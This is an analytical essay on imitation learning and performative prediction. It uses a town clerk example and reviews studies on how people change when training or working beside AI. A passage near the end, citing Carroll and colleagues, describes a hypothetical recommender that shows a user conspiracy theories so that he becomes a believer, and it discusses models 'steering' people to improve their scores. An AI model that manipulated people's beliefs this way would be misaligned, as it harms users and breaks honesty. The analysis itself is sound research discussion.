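If the clerk's old habits return within ten working days, the town could try each arrangement for 100 working days at a time, and her earlier experience would affect at most a tenth of the results. But if she has permanently lost a skill, that loss would keep affecting the results however long each trial lasted.

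## How much do people change when an AI learns from them or works beside them?

The difference between the program's town and one where the clerk works alone depends on how much she reacts to the program. Psychologists, economists and doctors have begun to measure such reactions, but hardly any of their studies involve an imitator. Most participants believed they were training an AI, took advice from one, or had an AI's help and then lost it.

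### Teaching a machine to be fair

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers of less than 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used this game to test whether people behave differently when an AI learns from them. Each participant accepted or rejected 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers told 110 people that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and did not mention training to another 103. The trainers accepted fewer offers of $3 or less. The published test statistics imply a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations.

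To test whether those trainers simply wanted a more generous opponent next time, a second experiment added 107 people who knew that only others would face the AI. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training it for themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than people who weren't training anything, with differences of roughly 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations.

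Participants gave up very little money by rejecting offers. Rejecting $3 cost a participant 15 cents if the computer chose that round for payment, and it chose one round in 24, so the average cost was about 0.6 cents. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so the effect might be smaller with larger sums.

A program cloned from these answers would still satisfy the cloning bound, but the bound would compare it with the clerk as she acts while teaching. The town would be wrong to assume that she follows the same policy when nothing is learning from her. Suppose she normally refuses 30% of applications, but refuses 40% while she knows that the program is learning. Over a day of twenty independent files, her usual policy and her teaching policy are at a Hellinger distance of 0.46 (the square root of 0.21). With 1,000 recorded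 days, the bound puts the program within 0.19 of her teaching policy, so it is at least 0.27 away from her usual one. More data would only move the program closer to her teaching policy.

The change can also outlast the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Again, participants taught the AI to be fair whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited them to play again, this time without training an AI, and told them so. The former trainers still rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If a town announces its program in the clerk's third year, such a change breaks the assumption that all her recorded days come from one policy, and ending the training might not restore the earlier policy.

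The trainers' reasoning is less clear. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, warned in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the trainers may not have considered future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by rejecting whatever felt unfair.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this with three experiments in which the AI learned to respond to offers instead of making them. A calculating trainer would accept every offer, because she would collect the money now and produce an AI that accepts low offers later, but people rejected unfair offers. The researchers conclude that trainers rely more on intuition than on deliberation, although someone could decide, after careful thought, that fairness matters more to her than the money. Either way, the result contradicts the assumption that people act to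 maximise their earnings, which a system might make when inferring their goals from their actions.

Telling people that their data will train an AI may not be enough to change their behaviour. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), participants could choose whether to let their data train an AI and whether to read how it would be used. Most agreed to the training without reading the details, and they played like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers, but they had chosen to read, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. A second experiment found that long explanations had about the same effect as short ones. Data collected this way mix two groups of demonstrators, and if nobody records who read the explanation, realizability can fail as it did with the clerk's unrecorded moods.

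### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who wants a program to learn may choose her actions for what they will teach it. The clerk might refuse a borderline file she would normally approve, because she fears the program will learn the wrong lesson from an approval.

The best evidence of such behaviour comes from music recommendation, where a listener's responses determine what she hears next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) calls a user naive if she responds to each song as suits her at that moment. A strategic user gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. For example, she might skip a song she likes to avoid getting many similar ones.

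Researchers built a music player and asked 750 people to use it as they would their usual service. In a second session, they told participants different things about how the algorithm learned. People who thought it learned mainly from the "like" and "dislike" buttons used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who thought it learned mainly from listening time. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and they behaved differently from the other half on almost every measure, which makes it unlikely that people were only trying to please the experimenters. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving in similar ways on the services they normally use.

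A strategic listener's choices depend on what she believes about the algorithm. Her record doesn't contain that belief, so it is a hidden state for an imitator, and the two-mood example showed how a hidden state affects fairness. Her policy may also change the day the service announces a new algorithm, even though her taste in music has not.

People can also stop demonstrating. In August 2020, Unsplash, a website for free stock photographs, released a dataset of 25,000 of its images for uses including commercial AI training. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared the photographers in that dataset with others on the site. Those in the dataset left at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Their activity on Instagram didn't change in the same way, so they hadn't simply lost interest in photography.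 Professionals and more successful photographers reacted more strongly.

Unsplash chose curated nature photographs for the dataset rather than a random sample, and the photographers who take such pictures may differ from the rest. But the reaction was almost twice as strong among people with several images in the dataset as among those with one, and it grew after the public learned about more capable image generators. Both patterns suggest that the photographers were responding to AI.

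Across all contributors, new uploads became about 30% less novel relative to the existing stock, mainly because different people were now contributing. This breaks the assumption that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which can happen even if no individual changes how she works. A town with several clerks would have the same problem if the best ones refused to let their files be used.

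### Errors learned from an AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after the AI is gone. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease in invented tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. Some also saw recommendations from a supposed AI. It was right about five of the six types of sample and always wrong about the sixth, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other.

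In an experiment with 199 people, those who used the AI misclassified 35% of one type of sample, compared with 6% for those who didn't. When everyone then worked alone, the group that had used the AI still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others. In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate of those who started with the AI fell only from 37% to 33% when its recommendations stopped. Practicing first didn't protect those who started alone, and their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the AI appeared. About four in five participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

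The participants may have been slow to start paying attention again, or they may have learned a new rule. Results from samples split exactly 50/50, which they had never seen with the AI's advice, support the second explanation. Former AI users classified more of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias than other participants did (2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.2, in the first of the two experiments). Inattention alone wouldn't obviously have that effect.

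The participants were beginners at a made-up task, and the experiment took one session, so an experienced clerk might be much harder to mislead. If she did pick up the program's errors, fairness would fail whenever the program's past decisions influenced her more than the same decisions would have if she had made them herself. DAgger's labels would also be less useful, because the program could relearn its own mistakes from her. Audits would be weaker but would still work, because even if her error rate on the affected files rose to 33%, she would contradict the program in two thirds of them.

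Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, came close to testing fairness directly. In their two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds of a game in which each player can cooperate or exploit the other. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person. Every partner was actually a program following one of four simple strategies, so both groups faced the same behaviour. Each participant then played ten more rounds with a new partner, this time a real person.

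The label alone affected how people treated their next partner. In the first experiment, people who thought they had played with a bot were less cooperative with the next person (odds ratio 0.48). At that ratio, someone who would otherwise have cooperated 60% of the time would cooperate about 42% of the time. People were also more cooperative afterwards if their earlier partner had returned cooperation for cooperation than if it had acted at random.

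In the terms of the fairness proof, a fall in cooperation from 60% to 42% makes each refusal about 1.45 times as likely, and a run of ten refusals about 42 times as likely. Fairness rules out this dependence on who acted. The dependence doesn't appear in every game, though. In the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people accepted offers from an AI about as often as offers from another participant.

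### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most realistic evidence on whether people lose skills when an AI helps them comes from doctors. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage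 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter for *Fortune*, that the result had surprised him, and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the AI. The study can't establish this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists the weaknesses of its design: no randomisation, short study periods in a single country, and possible effects of the season, a general trend or a different mix of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

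A newer trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the earlier study.

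| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate looked higher afterwards than before, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for their patients and other factors, so they had apparently neither gained nor lost skill. Experienced doctors barely changed at any stage.

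The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. It overlaps with the Polish interval but excludes the Polish study's best estimate. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones a less attentive doctor misses first. And its AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results even while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result reassuring.

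Experienced doctors may lose skill when they work with AI, but current evidence does not establish that they do. If the Polish result is right, records from before and after the AI's arrival describe different policies, whereas the cloning bound assumes they describe the same one.

The town would also have trouble noticing a loss of this size. If the share of files in which the clerk finds a problem fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, the sequential test described earlier would need about 485 audited decisions to detect the change. At 50 audits a year, that would take nearly ten years.

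### Help that weakens people and help that teaches them

In randomised laboratory trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working alone within minutes. In one trial, which The Decoder describes, some participants solved fraction problems with an AI but lost access to it before the last three. They then solved fewer problems than people who had never had the AI, and skipped almost twice as many. A second experiment, which corrected a flaw in the first, found the same pattern.

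Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by skipping. The result may reflect motivation more than ability, and some people may just have been annoyed at losing the tool. But motivation still matters when an imitator hands difficult files to a person. A clerk who has got used to the program deciding for her may be quicker to send a hard file back for more documents, and the usual models of interactive learning leave out this reaction.

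How the AI helps seems to matter too. MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports on 67 people who judged news headlines and pictures over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but the article connects the study to a "dependency paradox", in which people do worse once the help is gone. MIT News adds that some of the chatbot's conversational styles were associated with better independent judgment later.

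A program that coached the clerk would be good for the fund's applicants, but it would violate the assumption of a stationary demonstrator, which rules out any change in how the clerk decides, for better or worse. It would also violate fairness, because a clerk working alone would not have had the coaching.

### How long the changes last, and who was studied

Most of these changes appeared within one sitting, and few researchers checked whether they lasted. Few of the studies in the table involved an AI that was learning from the participants.

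| Study | Length | Was an AI learning from the participants? |
|---|---|---|
| Treiman and colleagues (2023) | About 6 minutes | The researchers told the trainers so |
| Treiman and colleagues (2024) | Two sessions | The researchers told the trainers so |
| Cen and colleagues | Two listening sessions | The researchers told them so |
| Vicente and Matute | One session | No |
| Harrell and Traeger | 20 rounds of a game | No |
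| MIT | Four weeks | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Six months | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Three and a half years in all | No |
| Peukert and colleagues | Months to years | Unsplash offered their photographs for training |

Only the Unsplash study combines real work, a long period and AI training, and its photographers did not work beside a program that copied their decisions. None of these studies followed a person whose choices trained an imitator that then took over part of her job, which is the situation the theorems describe. The colonoscopy software only gives advice, and the doctor still performs every examination. A clerk who hands over 95% of her files loses far more practice than the doctor does, so the medical results may underestimate how much she would change.

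The laboratory results have the opposite problem. A person who changes her behaviour for six minutes, for less than a cent a round, may change it back within a week of ordinary work, so even a real reaction could have little effect on four years of files.

A better study could randomly assign half the clerks in a large office to work beside an imitator trained on their own files, while the other half worked alone. Every month, all the clerks would decide the same set of old cases without help. Changes among the clerks working alone would show drift, and any additional change in the other group would show reaction.

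The office would need about 820 test decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one. Ten clerks per group, each deciding twenty old cases a month, would take about four months, or longer if the clerks differ a lot from one another. A town with one clerk can't run this study because it has nobody to compare her with.

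## Where does repeated retraining on people who adapt end up?

An office that found such a reaction would probably retrain its program on the clerks' new decisions. The clerks would then work beside a different program, and might change again. As this repeats, their decisions can settle, swing back and forth, or keep moving further from where they started.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the standard theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes a default more likely.

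### Sensitivity, stability and optimality

In place of a single fixed distribution, Perdomo and colleagues use a *distribution map*, $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of examples that people produce while a model with parameters θ is in use. The map is ε-*sensitive* if, for any two models θ and θ′,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(\theta),\mathcal D(\theta')\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

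$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, $W_1$ is the least average distance the earth must travel to turn one heap into the other. A demonstrator who never reacts has ε = 0.

A model is *performatively stable* if it minimizes loss on the data that people produce while it is in use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes loss when each model is evaluated on the data that people would produce in response to that model. Stability therefore compares models with people's reactions held fixed, as ordinary regret does, while optimality lets the reactions change with the model, as policy regret does.

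An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between the stable and optimal programs. Suppose the clerk alone would approve 60% of applications from renters and 40% from homeowners. The program predicts her approval rates, and for every ten points a prediction is above or below 50%, her rate moves three points in the same direction. The stable program predicts 64.3% for renters, and she approves 64.3%. The optimal program predicts 75%, and she approves 67.5%. The optimal program's prediction doesn't match her approval rate, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.225 against 0.230) because it has made her decisions more predictable.

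The main theorem concerns retraining in rounds, where each new model minimises the loss on the data that people produced with the previous one. Let γ be the strong convexity of the loss, which is its minimum curvature, and let β be its smoothness, which limits how fast its slope changes as the model or the data change. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces after θ, then

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

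Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ, which moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, each round brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable model wherever it starts. If ε is at or above γ/β, retraining may never converge.

Under a further condition on the loss, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all models once people have reacted.

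### Ten questions

Perdomo and colleagues use an example with a single number to prove that retraining can fail. The version here starts from 10 instead of 1.

Suppose the clerk asks each applicant ten questions when she works alone. The town then adds a program that asks questions first. The answers raise new points, so she asks ε extra questions for each question the program asks. If the program asks θ questions, she asks 10 + εθ. After each round, the programmers reset the program to ask her latest average number of questions. With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1.

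| ε | Questions asked by successive programs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 19, 27.1, 34.4 | Settles at 100 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 every round |
| 1.1 | 10, 21, 33.1, 46.4 | Rises faster and faster |
| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |

For any ε between −1 and 1, the program settles at 10/(1 − ε) questions. It comes within one question of that number after four rounds when ε is 0.5 and after 43 when ε is 0.9. Once it settles, the program matches the clerk perfectly, but with an ε of 0.9 they both ask 100 questions, while she would ask ten on her own.

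This outcome depends on the clerk adding to what the program does. Suppose she instead moves a fraction ε of the way from her own habit towards the program's, so that she asks (1 − ε) × 10 + εθ. Retraining then brings the program back to 10 for any ε below 1, and exact imitation does no lasting harm.

A small bias in the program changes this. If every new program asks one more question than the clerk did in its training data, the program settles at 10 + 1/(1 − ε) questions and the clerk at one fewer. With an ε of 0.9, the program asks 20 questions and she asks 19. An evaluation would find an error of one question, the same as at the start, although she now asks nine more questions than she did then. This biased version isn't in the paper, but it may describe language models better, since they overuse certain words.

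The town may be able to work out how she would act alone. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two consecutive retrainings are enough to do this if the reaction is linear and constant. In the first row of the table, the program rises by 5 and then by half as much, 2.5, so ε is 0.5. Subtracting half of 10 from 15 leaves 10, her original number.

The method fails if she is also changing for her own reasons. If her own number rises from 10 to 11 before the second retraining, the programs ask 10, 15 and 18.5 questions. The same calculation then gives an ε of 0.7 and an original number of 8, which implies her own number fell when it actually rose. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models both people's reactions and drift from outside causes, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) studies how uncertainty carries through repeated retraining when researchers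 must estimate the sensitivity from data.

Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge when ε is above 1. For example, when ε is 1.1, a penalty that halves each new program's number makes that number settle at 11.1 questions. But the clerk then asks 22.2, so the program no longer imitates her.

### People who adapt gradually

The basic theory assumes that people react fully and at once to the current model and forget all earlier ones. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the current model. Retraining then converges if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1. For squared error, this lowers the threshold for ε from 1 to 1/2.

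Suppose the clerk in the example is also influenced by her own last average, so that she asks 10 + ε × (her last average) + ε × (the program's number). The program copies her last average, so the two terms add up to 2ε times that number. With an ε of 0.4, the number of questions now settles at 50 instead of 16.7. With an ε of 0.5, it grows without limit instead of settling at 20.

Slow adaptation alone doesn't have this effect. If she moves only a tenth of the way towards 10 + 0.5θ each round, retraining still ends at 20, but it takes 45 rounds instead of four to come within one question of it. A short trial would therefore show little change even if the final change were large.

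People's tastes can adapt in the same way. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users who repeatedly pick their favourite from several outputs of a generative model. The next model trains on those picks, and the users' preferences then move towards its average output. If each new model trains only on these picks, an output with a large enough initial lead eventually replaces all the others, and the users come to prefer it.

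Mixing in enough data from a fixed reference collection gives the loop a single end point, regardless of where it starts. The amount needed depends on how sharply users choose. Wei and colleagues bound how strongly one round of retraining responds to changes. Their bound guarantees convergence only if reference data make up more than five sixths of the training set, although less may be enough in practice.

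Hardt gets a more encouraging result for language models by leaving out human adaptation. If a tenth of the data in every round is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the error shrinks by a tenth per round, to about 35% of its starting size after ten rounds. This assumes that the fresh text always comes from the same distribution. If its writers have already picked up the model's habits, the fresh text no longer ties the model to how people wrote before.

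### Above the threshold

Some reactions are too abrupt for any finite ε to bound. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. A tiny change in a prediction that moves it across the cutoff can then change a pupil's prospects considerably.

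In a simple case, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts at most one half and 0 if it predicts more. No single model is stable, and retraining on only the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all the data so far, as DAgger does, brings the predictions closer and closer to one half.

Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this result. In their version, each prediction comes from a model picked afresh at random from the T models that an online learner produces. On average, this mixture is stable to within the learner's static regret divided by T. The proof requires a bounded loss but no assumption about how people react, and a similar result holds when reactions depend on every earlier model. By contrast, when the sensitivity is above the threshold, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

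But stability is a weak requirement. Suppose the program with an ε of 1.1 may ask at most 1,000 questions. When it asks 1,000, the clerk asks 1,110. No permitted program fits her better, so the one that asks 1,000 is stable despite the mismatch.

The theory also covers performative reinforcement learning, in which the learner's policy changes the rewards and the effects of actions. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic prove in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that repeated optimisation with a penalty term converges to a stable policy under suitable assumptions about the environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) considers environments that take time to respond.

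Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies what a mixture of policies can achieve when the environment may react in any way. *Local* stability weights each situation by how often the policies in use reach it. Mandal's algorithm approaches local stability without assuming anything about the reaction, and the remaining gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds. *Global* stability also counts what a rival policy could gain by reaching other situations. Mandal constructs a case in which no mixture comes close to global stability, even though exact local stability is possible. A town's program could therefore look stable in the cases that arise under it, while a different program would do better by leading to other cases.

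Retraining can also get stuck at its starting policy. In a simulation with five states and four actions, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started from a policy that chose every action equally often. That policy was already stable, so retraining never changed it, while a method that accounted for the environment's reaction found a better one.

### Do people move towards the predictions?

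In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026), predictions became more accurate even though the predictor didn't change. Participants could take both boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the person would take only that box, and otherwise nothing. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each one. Accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the "AI" was a script that made the same prediction every time.

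Naito and Shirado interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payments may explain it as well. Accuracy rose only in the group for which the script always predicted that people would take both boxes. The second box was always empty for these people, so anyone who took it alone got nothing and had a good reason to take both next time.

An earlier study in the same paper avoids this problem, because its 601 participants chose only once. When the instructions attributed the prediction to a random generator, 15.3% took only the second box, compared with 45.0% when they attributed it to an AI, in the version without a chat beforehand. The change of label alone would have made a script that always predicted this choice about three times as accurate, but would have reduced the accuracy of one that always predicted both boxes from about 85% to 55%. People clearly reacted to the idea of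 being predicted, though not necessarily in the direction of the prediction.

Neither study retrained anything. Language models come closer to the full loop, because people read their output and later models train on what people write and say.

*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) looked for this influence in science and technology podcasts. It compared how often speakers used each word after ChatGPT's release with an estimate of how often they would have used it otherwise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 15 showed a credible change. Among the twelve words with the clearest changes, eleven became more common and "underscore" became rarer. For the top 1% of ChatGPT's favoured words, the average upward shift in trend was about seven times that for the whole vocabulary and more than twice the upper limit expected by chance.

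*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds that unscripted speech has moved "moderately and selectively" towards the models' vocabulary. The shift is much smaller than in written English, where much of the change probably comes from people using AI to write. Some of the words may already have been growing more popular, in which case the models only sped up the trend.

Written work is harder to interpret. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) finds that essays in an online course became longer and less varied in vocabulary after ChatGPT's release. The data don't show which essays an AI wrote and which came from students whose own style had changed. The difference matters little for training a future imitator if both kinds enter its data as human writing, but only the second kind shows that people have adapted.

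### When agreement rises

A program's agreement with people can therefore improve because the people have changed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call the two ways of predicting well *learning* and *steering*. Let φ be the model that was in use when the existing data came in, and let R(θ, D) be the loss of model θ on distribution D. The loss of θ once people have reacted to it is

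$$R(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))=R(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))+\big[R(\theta,\mathcal D(\theta))-R(\theta,\mathcal D(\phi))\big].$$

Learning reduces the first term by fitting people as they are now. Steering makes the difference in brackets negative by changing them.

Suppose the town installs a program that always asks 20 questions and never retrains it. The clerk still asks 10, so the squared error is 100. If ε is 0.5, she moves to 20 and the error falls to zero. All of that improvement comes from steering. Audits against her current decisions would show the program getting better and better, although nobody had changed it.

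Testing the program on files from before its arrival would show an error of 100 throughout. Old files gradually become a poor test, because the clerk might have changed even without the program. A larger office could also test the program against a control group of clerks who work alone, as in the study proposed earlier.

The program's influence on the clerk may be good. Suppose it detects that payslips from one employer always carry the same serial number, and the clerk learns to check for it. Her decisions move towards the program's because she now recognises a forgery she used to miss, and the town shouldn't try to reverse that. The influence is also good in the biased version of the example if the extra question is a good one, because the clerk then asks more good questions than she would have alone.

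The town can't tell from agreement alone whether the clerk has improved or has picked up errors from the program, as people did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. It needs evidence that depends on neither the clerk nor the program, such as later checks on whether applicants had concealed income. If these show that she makes fewer mistakes than before, she has learned something useful. No such check exists for choices of style or taste, such as how often to use a word in a podcast, because they have no correct answer.

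## After the person has changed, whom does the guarantee describe?

The town can use later checks on income to learn whether the clerk makes fewer mistakes than she used to, but those checks don't settle which version of her the program should match. One example is the clerk who stopped checking so many bank details once the program was handling most payments. Four years after the program arrived, the share of payments she checks might be as follows.

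| Version of the clerk | Share of payments she checks |
|---|---|
| On the day before the program arrived | 99% |
| Now | 50% |
| Now, if the program had never acted | 97% |
| Her whole pattern of response | 50% beside the program, 97% alone |
| Now, if she had changed only in ways she approves | 90% |

The 97% figure is based on the assumption that she would have relaxed slightly anyway, because banks had added their own checks, and the 90% figure on the assumption that, after some thought, she would skip the check only for accounts the fund has paid before.

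A program that checks 50% of payments matches the clerk as she is now but is a very poor match for the clerk in three of the other rows. A guarantee is useful to the town only if it refers to a well-defined version of the clerk, data can show how that version acts, and there is some reason to want a program that resembles her.

### The clerk then and the clerk now

The clerk decides only twenty files a day, so the records from a single date are too few to determine her policy. The programmers have to pool records from a period around that date and assume that she stayed the same throughout. Apart from this problem, the clerk as she was on a given date is the easiest to identify, because her records already exist and nothing the program does later can change them.

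A guarantee about the current clerk needs continuing evidence from queries or audits. "Now" also has to cover a long period, because a small number of audits gives only a rough estimate of her behavior. If she checks half of her payments, 50 audits over a year estimate that rate only to within about 14 percentage points.

It is less clear that either clerk is worth copying. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems that try to satisfy a person's preferences and may change them in the process. In their model, each possible state of mind has its own reward function, so the same action can score well in one state and badly in another. For example, a recommender system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first scores −100 but turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100.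 A system that adds up his scores as they arrive gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

A system that always uses Bob's original preferences would never start turning him into a believer. But if he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and if he changed his mind by chance, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences an AI should maximise.

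| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Often rewards changing her |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in her early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping her develop better |
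| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how she develops | May allow almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person at this moment, with no planning ahead | Can still influence her, as clickbait does |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | May allow only inaction |

They liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the objective in the second row, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. They conclude that every objective on the list either risks influencing the person in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical.

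An imitator doesn't optimise for anyone's satisfaction, so copying the current clerk gives it no incentive to make her careless. But if she does become careless and drops to 50%, it will copy the decline as readily as it would copy an improvement.

### Her whole pattern of response

Because Cohen and colleagues model the demonstrator as a fixed history-dependent policy, they don't have to choose a date. The careful clerk and the relaxed clerk are the same policy after different histories, so the demonstrator is well defined however much she reacts to the AI.

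But a program that skips half the checks then counts as a faithful copy. Cohen and colleagues write that imitation aims at actions like the demonstrator's, while its purpose is for events to unfold as they would have with her. A program that imitates the relaxed clerk achieves the aim but not the purpose. They also remark that imitation loses its point if the world responds differently to identical actions, and this applies even when the clerk is the part of the world that responds differently.

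The clerk's full pattern of behavior also includes what she would do if she had made every past decision herself. A learner that had the full pattern could therefore predict how she would act without exposure to the program, but it can't learn that part from observations of her working beside the program.

### The clerk who never met the program

Suppose the imitator's list contains two models of the clerk. In both, she checks 99% of payments before the program arrives and 50% after four years beside it. In the first, she would still be checking 97% if she had worked alone. In the second, boredom would have brought her down to 50% anyway. Every decision she has actually made is equally likely under both models, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative weight. If the first model's prior weight was three times the second's, the ratio will still be three to one after a million files.

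The imitator's answer about the unexposed clerk therefore comes entirely from its prior. The files show a fall of 49 points, which is the sum of drift and reaction, and the two can't be separated using the files alone. If every clerk in an office works beside the program, adding their files only gives more examples of the same sum. Random audits don't help either, because every randomly chosen file still goes to someone who works beside the program.

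Randomly assigning clerks, as proposed earlier, would separate the two. Carroll and colleagues don't discuss this. The calculations below use invented but plausible numbers.

Suppose ten clerks, chosen at random, never use the program. If the changes in individual clerks' rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average change across the ten has a standard error of 1.6 points, even if each clerk decides thousands of files. The office can add this average change to the old rate of a clerk who does use the program to estimate what her rate would have been without it, but the estimate will typically be off by about 5 points. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the program. Random assignment therefore supports a guarantee about the typical clerk who doesn't use the program much better than one about a named person.

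It also takes much more staff time. If the program usually leaves clerks only 5% of their files, ten clerks who decide all of theirs do as much extra work as 9.5 full-time clerks. Their applicants miss out on any improvements the program brings.

The comparison weakens with time, because the ten clerks talk to colleagues and meet applicants who have learned what the program accepts. Suppose a tenth of the clerks still unaffected pick up the full reaction each year, and the office doesn't notice. The office would then measure a true reaction of 47 points as 28 after five years and 16 after ten. Eventually the clerks retire, and their replacements may have used similar programs since school.

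Keeping records from before the program requires little beyond storage and protecting applicants' privacy. The records also need to predate the program's announcement, because people who know they are training an AI may already behave differently, as they did in the ultimatum game.

Old records are accurate at first and then go out of date as fast as she drifts. If her refusal rate would have wandered by about 3 percentage points a year in no particular direction, the records would typically be off by 6 points after four years and 9 after nine. If it would have moved steadily in one direction by 2 points a year, they would be off by 8 and 18 points. Old records also contain nothing about situations that arose later, such as a new kind of forged payslip.

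The two sources work best together, with a clerk's old records giving her starting point and the unexposed group giving the change since then.

Carroll and colleagues also define influence by comparison with an unexposed person. An AI influences someone if her preferences develop differently from how they would have if the AI had always done nothing. They assume this natural development is known and concede that "doing nothing" is hard to specify in practice.

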